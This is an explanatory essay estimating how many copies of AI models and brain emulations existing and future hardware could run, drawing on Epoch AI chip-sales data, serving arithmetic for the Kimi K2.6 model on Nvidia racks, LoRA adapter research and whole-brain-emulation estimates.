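# How fast the hardware for running digital minds can grow: chip plants, electric power, data centers and automated manufacturing

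## What running a mind requires and how the hardware is made

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes two kinds. One is an artificial intelligence, which engineers could build from whatever algorithms work, with little or no resemblance to the human psyche. The other is an upload, or brain emulation ("em" for short), a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. AI models already run in commercial data centers in large numbers, while nobody has emulated a human brain. People disagree about whether either kind would have experiences, but the answer does not change the hardware needed to run it.

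Both could multiply far faster than people do. A child takes nine months to gestate and then, as Sotala points out, two or three decades to become productive, whereas an operator can copy a digital mind very quickly and at no cost beyond access to hardware. The size of a digital population therefore depends mainly on hardware, much as the size of a human one depends on food and medicine. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, write that exact reproduction is easy "provided computer hardware is available", and that numbers could then grow exponentially or faster until some other limit stops them. They add that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as its output covers its cost. They support this with the long fall in the price of computation, but falling prices don't show how many months it takes to build a chip plant or connect a data center to the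 grid, which determines whether the stock of hardware doubles in years or much faster.

### Why the copy is cheap and the running is not

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long file of numbers fixed by training. Copying the file takes minutes, but running the model requires a chip to do a new round of arithmetic with those numbers for every word or piece of a word the model produces. The model uses processors, memory and electric power for as long as it runs. Each separate run of the model, with its own record of what it is doing, is an instance. Many instances can share one set of weights in a machine's memory, but each also needs some memory of its own, so adding a second instance takes less memory than starting the first.

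*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, an interview transcript, notes that Microsoft can issue as many copies of Windows as it likes, while the amount of hardware depends on how much somebody spends on it. Companies that sell access to AI models have to pay for more hardware as use grows. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim explains that a heavy user of an ordinary online service costs the provider little more than a light user, whereas ten times the use of an AI model costs roughly ten times as much. If ten times as many people used AI ten times as heavily, providers would need close to a hundred times the computing power.

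The computing power needed to run a brain emulation is far less certain. Sotala reports a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that an emulation running in real time would most likely need between 10^18 and 10^25 arithmetic operations a second. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center in Texas has a planned capacity of about 2 × 10^21 operations a second, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. If raw arithmetic were the only limit, Abilene could run 2,000 emulations at the low estimate, while a single emulation at the high estimate would need 5,000 data centers of that size. An artificial intelligence might need much less computing power than an emulation, since its designers don't have to copy biology.

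Shulman and Bostrom note that running a mind faster takes more hardware, nearly in proportion to the speed at first and more than in proportion as speeds approach the limits of the technology. Well below those limits, a mind that thinks ten times as fast needs roughly as much hardware as ten minds at the original speed.

### Counting copies

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic:

number of running copies = hardware stock × useful work per unit of hardware ÷ work needed per copy

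Suppose a data center has 1,000 chips, each delivering 400 trillion useful operations a second after accounting for time lost waiting for data, and each copy of the model needs 4 trillion. The data center can then run 1,000 × 400 ÷ 4 = 100,000 copies. Another 1,000 chips would raise that to 200,000. With the original chips, better serving software that lifts useful work per chip to 600 trillion operations a second would raise it to 150,000, and a smaller model that does the same job with 2 trillion would raise it to 200,000. All three changes together would multiply the number of copies by six, to 600,000. If the owner instead switched to a larger model that needs 8 trillion, half of the original 100,000 copies would have to stop.

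Chips differ in computing speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

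Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. This is a real weakness when the question is how well hardware can run copies. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) models the serving of a language model with four hardware properties: arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) and the delay when chips have to synchronize. The H100-equivalent captures only the first. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of findings from November 2026, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold. Useful work per H100-equivalent therefore rose about 1.8-fold, at least for that kind of work.

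The computation needed per copy has probably fallen even faster, though it is harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, not from less computation per copy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier models. But operators who want the best minds available may spend the savings on larger models that think for longer. The number of copies can therefore grow faster or slower than the hardware.

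### From wafer to power connection

A handful of companies design AI chips, and Nvidia is the best known. Most of them own no chip plant and send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon with room for dozens of large processors. Lithography machines project patterns of light onto the coated wafer, and other tools then etch and fill those patterns, building the circuits layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print with it.

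SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. HBM is the most expensive component of the finished chip. TSMC then joins the processor and HBM on a single silicon base, a packaging process it calls CoWoS. The AI chip is then complete, but it still needs the equipment it plugs into. Epoch AI estimated that four large designers spent about $53 billion on chip components in 2025, a figure that excludes everything around the chips in a data center.

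Server makers mount the chips in racks with ordinary processors and networking equipment, so that many chips can work as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 AI chips and stands a little over two meters tall. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a typical rack in a data center without AI. The data center shelters the racks and removes their heat, now with liquid running through metal plates on the chips, because fans can't remove it fast enough. The power connection brings electricity from the grid or from generators on the site. The Abilene data center is planned to run on its own natural-gas plant at first and connect to the grid later. Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

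A shortage anywhere along this chain holds up the rest. Chips can't run without electricity, and processors can't be made into AI chips without memory. The input that currently limits production is the binding constraint, and more of the other inputs won't help until its shortage eases. According to Epoch AI, the binding constraint in late 2025 was perhaps HBM. When suppliers relieve one constraint, another becomes binding, and one shortage can also cause another. Heim says that memory makers want to expand but lack clean-room space, and that the few companies able to build such plants have no free capacity. He says one reason suppliers don't simply build ahead of demand is that TSMC, for example, would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and ran it less than 80 percent full.

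### Measuring growth

The hardware stock is everything installed at a given moment, and the flow is what manufacturers and builders add to it in a quarter or a year. The two often grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

The stock of chips can keep growing after annual production levels off, but its growth rate falls. Suppose factories add 10 million chips a year to a stock of 10 million. The stock doubles in the first year, needs two more years to double again, and four more after that. To keep the doubling time constant, production must grow at the same rate as the stock, which requires new chip plants and power stations as well as full use of the old ones. Better chips somewhat reduce the number needed. Epoch AI finds that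 performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that 40 percent of the growth in computing used for training came from more chips, about 27 percent from better ones and about 33 percent from longer training runs, which use existing chips for more months without adding to the stock.

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. If it multiplies by *g* each year, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*.

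| Growth per year | Doubling time | Total growth if it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33x | 29 months | about 4x |
| 2x | 12 months | 32x |
| 2.5x | 9 months | about 98x |
| 3.3x | 7 months | about 390x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 100,000x |

The 2.5x row roughly matches the pace at which quarterly sales of new AI computing capacity have grown since 2024. The right-hand column shows why any projection that extends such a rate for long needs to consider what would have to be built.

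Lead time is the delay between a decision to add capacity and the first useful output. For Abilene, it is around two years from the start of construction to the planned 1.2 gigawatts. It can be much shorter. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after being told the job would take two years. Chip statistics don't show all of this delay, because Epoch AI's sales database aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and some of those don't yet have a building to go into.

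Capacity can double quickly even when lead times are long, because builders can start larger projects before earlier ones finish. A two-year lead time is compatible with a nine-month doubling time, but builders have to commit money early. At 2.5x growth a year, an order placed today for delivery in two years has to be sized for a flow of new capacity about six times the present one. Lead time limits growth much more tightly when the new capacity must itself produce the next round, as with a factory that builds factories, because the second generation cannot start until the first one works.

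### The first copies need no new factory

When software for a new kind of mind first becomes available, many chips are already in use for other work, and operators can immediately load copies of the software onto them. The capacity available for this is called the hardware overhang. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026.

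In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, includes an overhang in his definition of powerful AI. He writes that the resources used to train the model can then run millions of instances of it, a number he matches to the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, and that each instance works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a developer's expectation about a system he is defining, and whether it holds depends on how much computation each copy needs. The same hardware could run far fewer copies of a model that took little computation to train but a lot to run, or of an emulation near the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

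The overhang also extends past the developer's own machines, since the leading AI companies use only part of the world's AI computing power and could rent or buy more. Its size depends on whether the hardware or the software for digital minds is ready last, which economists and futurists dispute. Suppose the first copies occupy a tenth of the world's suitable chips. Their number can then grow tenfold without any new chips, as fast as operators can outbid the machines' existing users. If the software stays the same, the next tenfold increase requires new hardware and takes about two and a half years, with the stock of chips growing 2.5x a year.

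## Calculations of what one more copy costs

How many copies the existing chips could run depends on how much of their capacity each additional copy uses. For some language models, anyone can now estimate this fairly closely, because developers publish the models' weights and dimensions, and chip makers publish their hardware's specifications.

### One model on one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index, running on the GB200 version of Nvidia's 72-chip rack. The model has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. It can read 576 terabytes a second from that memory and perform 7.2 × 10^17 low-precision (4-bit) operations a second.

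A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores a set of numbers for each one in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), which it uses when processing later tokens. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights and the whole cache again for every new token. The cache serves as the copy's record of what it has read and written so far. For K2.6, it takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens.

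Prefill mostly uses arithmetic, while decoding mostly uses memory bandwidth. K2.6 applies only 32 billion of its weights to any one token, so 8,000 tokens of input take the rack about 1 millisecond of arithmetic. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack reads the weights 1,000 times, at almost 0.9 milliseconds each. With batching, the rack advances many copies by one token together, so it reads the weights once for all of them and reads only their caches separately.

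The rack can also do the prefill for one batch while it decodes another. The time for a batch of *B* copies to read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000 tokens each is then the longer of two totals:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The totals are equal at about 870 copies. Each additional copy raises the rack's output until that point. After that, arithmetic limits the output, so more copies split the same output into smaller shares.

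Real machines do worse, so Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The estimate also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks the guesses in a single pass. Together, these changes lower the estimate from 640,000 output tokens a second per rack to about 400,000.

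That number is an extrapolation and could easily be off by a factor of two. The uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark runs fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput, and even the largest of those runs produced much less than a full rack's output.

### How many fit and how many run

With the weights loaded, the rack has 12.9 terabytes of memory left, enough for about 46,000 caches of 280 megabytes, but it can't run that many copies at a useful speed. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second, counting the wait for prefill, as roughly the slowest pace users find acceptable. At 400,000 tokens a second in total, the rack can run about 11,400 copies at that pace, each using roughly 10 watts. Longer contexts reduce both the number of caches that fit and the number of copies that can run.

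| Context of each copy | Cache of each copy | Copies that fit in memory | Copies that can run at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 11,400 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 15,000 | about 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | about 300 |

The last two entries on the right are rougher because they come from dividing Epoch AI's totals for all GB200 and GB300 racks by the number of racks.

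These estimates are also too pessimistic for a mind that persists. Epoch AI assumes each request starts from scratch, so the rack processes 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens it writes. A copy that stays in memory between turns skips most of that work. At 35 tokens a second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each step, and the fixed delay takes up 5 of them. The rack can move about 4 terabytes in the remaining time at 30 percent of its rated bandwidth, enough to read the weights once and around 800 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each. It could therefore run about 800 copies with long memories continuously, and speculative decoding would raise the number.

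Copies that fit in memory but aren't running are paused, and they don't need expensive memory. An operator can move a paused copy's cache to ordinary server memory or a disk, where one terabyte holds about 3,600 copies at 8,000 tokens each. The operator can also delete the cache and keep only the text, which takes about 30 kilobytes per copy, so a one-terabyte drive would hold tens of millions of copies. Rebuilding a cache from the text through prefill takes a millisecond or two of the rack's time. A headcount that combines paused and running copies is therefore almost useless for estimating hardware.

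### Few fast copies or many slow ones

An estimate of how many copies can run at once needs to include their speed, because the same 400,000 tokens a second could support 11,400 copies at 35 tokens a second or 4,000 at 100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 percent of its computing power, with each copy thinking at 50 times human speed (500 words a second). If halving the speed always doubled the number of copies, the same chips could run 50 million copies at human speed.

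When copies already run fast, speeding them up further cuts the rack's total output much more than proportionally. In Epoch AI's formula, before the corrections for real machines, each copy in a batch of 870 gets about 770 tokens a second. If the operator cuts the batch to 100, each copy gets about 1,090, only 40 percent more, while the rack's total output falls to a sixth because it spends nearly all its time rereading the weights for a few copies.

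The fixed delay of 5 milliseconds a step is an even harder limit, because it holds each copy to at most 200 steps a second, or about 600 tokens a second if speculative decoding yields three tokens a step. AI 2027 forecasts 500 words a second, which is more than 650 tokens a second at the usual three quarters of a word per token. That is slightly faster than K2.6 can run on this rack, so reaching the forecast speed would require a smaller model, better software or faster machines.

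Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates when adding chips stops making a language model faster. Spreading the model over more chips shortens the time needed to read its weights, because each chip reads a smaller part. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and Erdil models the resulting delay as growing with roughly the square root of the number of chips. Past a certain number, more chips make the model slower. At the fastest setting, each token takes about three times as much chip time as at the cheapest setting.

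Erdil's derivation assumes short contexts, a network with unlimited capacity and a model that uses all its weights for every token, so it doesn't apply exactly to K2.6. But it roughly matches commercial practice. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum.

### Copies that keep what they learn

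These calculations assume that the copies use identical weights and differ only in their contexts. A year in a job changes a person's brain, and a digital mind might need to learn in a similar way. If every copy of K2.6 kept its own changed weights, at 0.5 terabytes per copy, the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory would hold 26 copies.

A rack running copies with different weights would also lose most of its output, because each copy's weights must be read from memory separately. Generating a token for one copy requires reading only the 32 billion weights in use, about 16 gigabytes. At 30 percent of rated bandwidth, that still limits the whole rack to about 11,000 tokens a second, compared with 400,000 when the copies share weights.

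Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise in wide commercial use. It leaves the original weights unchanged and gives each customized copy its own small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the customized copy uses *W* + *AB*, where *A* and *B* are long, thin matrices. A *W* with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million numbers, while *A* and *B* at a typical width of 64 have about a million between them. The server does the multiplication by *W* for the whole batch together, then adds each copy's correction. The pairs of thin matrices for all the layers make up an adapter.

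*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested how many adapters one chip could serve. On a single Nvidia A100 running a 7-billion-weight model, the system handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When each adapter was merged into a complete copy of the model, the chip ran out of memory at around five copies. The 2,000 adapters weren't all running at once; most were stored in the server's ordinary memory, and the system loaded each one onto the chip when a request needed it.

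Others soon began using the method. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public web application that offered thousands of users 25 customized versions of one model from a single A100. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that by late 2025 cloud providers were running hundreds of adapters on a cluster, and that an adapter was usually about 1 percent of the model's size.

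For K2.6, 1 percent is 5 gigabytes, and the rack's memory would hold about 2,400 copies with an adapter and an 8,000-token context each. I would treat 1 percent as optimistic

 for this model, because K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts design, with its weights divided into many specialized blocks ("experts") of which each token uses a few. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, show that adapters for such models need separate parts for every expert. An adapter for Qwen3 30B A3B, a model of this type, takes 6.18 gigabytes on top of 60 gigabytes of weights. At that ratio, an adapter for K2.6 would take about 50 gigabytes and the rack would hold about 260 copies.

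Chen and colleagues also ran 256 adapters on eight chips and varied the share that could stay in the chips' memory. When that share was small, at least one request in twenty waited hundreds of seconds for its first token. Their solution moves the adapters to a separate set of chips that serves several copies of the main model, and it handled about three times as many requests within the time limits. Private memory still takes up chips, but operators can add those chips without duplicating the main model's weights.

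These experiments measured how quickly servers respond. Chen and colleagues list long-term memory and personalization among the uses of adapters, but they did not test whether an adapter can hold what a worker learns in a year. If it can't, adapters have to be larger, and the number of copies falls back toward 26.

A copy could instead keep what it learns as text in a longer context, which makes the size of the cache matter more. K2.6 already compresses its cache heavily, at the price of three to four times as much attention arithmetic during decoding. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the much smaller Llama 3 70B would need about 2.4 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens, nearly nine times as much as K2.6. (Part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's assumption that K2.6 stores its cache at one byte per number.)

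Servers can also share parts of the cache between copies. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes SemShareKV, a system that finds similar prompts from different users and reuses the stored results, and warns that such sharing creates serious privacy and security weaknesses. Sharing is easier for copies that split off from one original, because their histories are identical up to the split. If they use the same weights, they can share the cache for that history, and each copy needs to store only what came afterward.

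### What an emulation needs

Emulations of different people can't share most of their data in this way, because the synapses, the connections between neurons, make up most of that data and also largely determine who each person is. The emulations could share little beyond the program and general facts about how neurons behave.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the memory and arithmetic needed to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of biological detail. The table converts some of these estimates into numbers of GB200 racks.

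| What the program tracks | Memory | Racks to hold it | Operations per second | Racks to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 TB | 4 | 10^15 | under 1 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 TB | 600 | 10^18 | 2 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10,000 TB | 750 | 10^22 | 14,000 |
| Chemical metabolism within each neuron | 1 million TB | 75,000 | 10^25 | 14 million |

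The right-hand column uses the rack's peak speed at 4-bit precision. An emulation would need more precise arithmetic and wouldn't reach the peak, so the true numbers would be several times higher. Even at the peak, one emulation at the third level would use half of the 27,000 GB200 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The highest estimate, for tracking single molecules, is 10^43 operations a second.

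In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) regard memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains. They find that El Capitan, a recent supercomputer, has 42,400 times the processing power of a leading 2004 supercomputer but only 540 times the memory. Their view largely reverses that of Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought running a brain in real time would be a more serious problem than storing it.

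The 2008 forecast for memory was too optimistic. It was that by 2019 a million dollars would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for a network of spiking neurons. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and supercomputers of its class typically cost about $600 million. Ordinary memory is cheaper, but not by enough to make the forecast correct.

Zanichelli and colleagues are no more certain than their predecessors about the total computing requirement, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They worked through two examples, one that treats each neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires, and another that divides each neuron into five compartments with realistic electrical behavior. They conclude that a human brain would need a large cluster, within the reach of systems like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time.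 A program that updates synapses only when a signal arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, could cut the arithmetic by a factor of a hundred or more. The saving is smaller in densely connected, highly active networks, and the program must still keep the state of every synapse in memory.

Neither example includes long-term changes in the synapses, so the emulated person would form no new memories. Both also leave out glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. A cluster the size of Colossus is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess. A human emulation is also likely a few decades off, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

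### Could copies of one emulation share?

Copies of the same emulation start out identical, which suggests they could share most of their data for a while. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures give a rough upper limit on the memory this would save. Their spiking network uses eight bytes per connection, four for where it leads and four for its current state. If copies share the wiring but keep separate states, the first needs the memory of 600 racks and each additional one needs 300, so sharing saves at most half. An additional copy of K2.6 needs 280 megabytes, compared with 500 gigabytes for the weights, a saving of more than 99.9 percent.

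An operator might reduce storage by keeping only each copy's differences from the original. Some of the state, such as the strength of each synapse, would match across copies at first. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that synapses can change within minutes and that the branches of neurons remodel over days or weeks, so the data unique to each copy would grow as the copies lived different lives, though nobody has measured how fast. Freezing the synapses would let the copies share them permanently, but would leave every copy unable to learn.

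The copies' moment-to-moment activity would diverge much sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos to make emulations of one brain behave differently, and they point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. An operator could prevent this by giving two copies exactly the same inputs and random numbers, but would then be paying to run the same computation twice.

Sharing memory doesn't save any arithmetic either. Simulating a brain at the level of electrical activity within neurons takes 14,000 racks for arithmetic and only 750 for memory, so the second copy needs nearly as much hardware as the first.

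### Models with unpublished designs

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish the kinds of numbers used in the K2.6 calculation. Epoch AI infers from prices that K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which costs 7.5 times as much per output token, but this inference depends on a guess about OpenAI's profit margin. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, had to assume that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion weights per token, a sixfold range that adds to the estimate's other uncertainties.

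That estimate counts human-equivalent workers instead of copies. It divides GPT-5's output, estimated at about 19 trillion tokens a day, by the number of tokens needed to match one person's working day. That number is about 240,000 if it is based on the speed of human thought, and between 800,000 and 8 million if it is based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people an hour. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and covers only tasks the model can already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common guess for the human brain's, 10^15 operations a second, gives only about 100,000 workers.

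A copy of K2.6 running nonstop at 35 tokens a second generates about 3 million tokens a day. By the same conversions, it would count as between 0.4 and 13 workers, and that range is wider than the likely error in the rack's throughput.

For a closed model, the private-weights case is the easiest to work out. If the model had five times as many weights as K2.6, at the same precision, the rack would hold five copies, each with its own weights. If the copies shared weights, the number the rack could run would depend on how many weights each token uses and how large the cache is. A developer can change both without changing the total number of weights.

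## Chip sales records and the growth of the stock

To get a worldwide total, we would multiply the copies one rack can run by the number of racks in the world. Nobody publishes the number of racks, and most chip designers keep their exact sales secret, so Epoch AI estimates these figures from the accounts, prices and construction sites that outsiders can see. Its sales database covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei.

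### From company accounts to a count of chips

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the team estimates the number of chips Nvidia and AMD sell by dividing revenue by price. AMD has said that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. The team estimates that about $1.5 billion of that came in the third quarter, including roughly $1.2 billion from AMD's main model, the MI300X. At about $12,500 each, that is 94,000 chips. Each has 1.3 times the rated arithmetic speed of an H100, so the database records about 125,000 H100-equivalents. Because the prices and the mix of models are uncertain, the team repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values.

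Google buys its TPU chips through Broadcom, a chip company that gives investors a rough idea of its revenue from custom AI chips. Amazon discloses less. Two of its campuses hold an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which You et al. judge to be about half of the total, so they estimate 2.5 million overall. For Huawei, they combine other analysts' figures.

Most of the 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. The estimates are least reliable for Amazon and most reliable for Nvidia, which helps because Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the total.

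The largest difference between the database and the hardware in use comes from the time it takes to install chips. By the end of 2025, designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. A constant delay lowers the total but has little effect on its growth rate.

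The database also never removes old chips. This hardly matters yet, since the chips it lists for 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8 percent of the 2025 total. It would matter more if growth slowed. Chips more than five years old make up only 1 percent of the total when cumulative sales grow 2.5x a year, but 27 percent when growth is 1.3x a year.

Smuggling mostly affects where chips are, because Nvidia's revenue already includes chips that buyers later divert. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported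 only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

Estimates of Chinese production vary widely, but the difference has little effect on the world total. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. The database uses a figure close to the higher estimate, and switching to the lower one would remove about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the world total. The database doesn't include other Chinese designers.

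### Has growth slowed?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022 (90 percent interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every 7 months. On October 29, it reported that quarterly additions to capacity had grown roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024, the latter a doubling every 9 months.

Most of the difference between these two figures comes from the years they cover, rather than from a slowdown during 2026. The January estimate describes total capacity, but it comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, which the October estimate also uses. The January estimate includes 2023, when Nvidia's sales jumped after the release of ChatGPT. The table shows running totals of the January data, in H100-equivalents.

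| Third quarter | Nvidia sales | Growth in a year | Sales of all five designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.07 million | | |
| 2023 | 0.34 million | 4.6x | |
| 2024 | 0.83 million | 2.4x | 1.4 million |
| 2025 | 2.4 million | 2.9x | 3.9 million |

From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales of all five designers grew about 2.6x a year. The January data therefore already included nearly the same growth rate that Epoch AI reported in October. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, so 2023 looks more like a temporary surge than the normal pace.

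Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, meaning that steady growth could plausibly have produced the same data. The timing of new chips may also explain the apparent slowdown. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

The total stock can slow down even when sales keep growing at the same rate. Suppose a year's additions equal *r* times the stock at the start of that year. The stock then grows by a factor of 1 + *r*. If additions grow by a factor of *g* each year, the next year's ratio is:

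*r* × *g* ÷ (1 + *r*)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so *r* was about 2. With *g* at 2.5, *r* falls to 1.67 the next year and 1.56 the year after. The stock therefore grows 2.67x and then 2.56x, gradually approaching 2.5x. It grew faster in 2025 because additions were large compared with the small stock left from earlier years. Its growth rate should fall slightly for a few more years, even if chip makers keep up their present pace.

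### More chips or better chips

The January data also show that growth came mostly from more powerful chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold rose 1.2x, from about 2.3 million to 2.7 million, while computing power per chip rose 2.4x, so the total computing power sold rose 2.9x. The increase per chip was well above the long-run average of 1.6x a year, mainly because Nvidia moved from its Hopper generation to Blackwell.

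The number of chips sold understates the electricity and money this growth required, because the newer chips use more power and cost more. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and costs about $25,000, while a B300, a Blackwell chip, is rated at 1,400 watts and costs about $43,000. The total rated power of the chips sold each quarter about doubled over the year, so computing power per watt rose only about 1.4x. Quarterly spending on the chips rose about 1.8x, from $29 billion to $51 billion, so computing power per dollar rose 1.6x. The spending figures are rough because the database keeps each model's price fixed over time.

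A new chip generation brings a large jump in performance in some years and little in others. In between, growth depends on making more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, mostly because Broadcom shipped more chips.

### Why copies can outgrow the hardware

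Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for long agentic tasks was growing 4.6x a year, compared with 2.6x for computing capacity. The higher figure comes from an index that rates chips on their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. At these rates, the number of copies of a fixed model doing such tasks would double every five and a half months, while computing capacity, which measures arithmetic alone, would double in almost nine months.

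Nvidia's H20 chip, which it sold in China, is an extreme example of the difference. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, but argues that the H20 may serve models better than the H100 does. Even if the two chips were only equal at serving, the standard count would understate the number of copies those H20s could run by a factor of almost seven.

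NVIDIA claims that its newer GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, for one model at one required speed. NVIDIA attributes the gain partly to linking 72 chips closely together. Buyers get that part of the gain only once, when they move to such racks, so 4.6x may be hard to sustain.

An earlier calculation by Epoch AI, from May 2026, gives a more cautious long-run estimate. It found that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4x a year and memory bandwidth 4.1x. Epoch expected the capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow only as fast as arithmetic capacity, the slower of the two, even with long contexts. On that view, the number of copies can keep growing faster than arithmetic capacity only if the models or the software that serves them become more efficient.

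### A worldwide count

The same calculation gives the worldwide serving capacity. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, enough for 48,000 racks. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could generate between 0.5 and 20 billion output tokens a second. Dividing that by 35 tokens a second per copy gives the number of copies that could run at once.

| Input per request | Output tokens a second, all racks | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
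|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | about 14 million |

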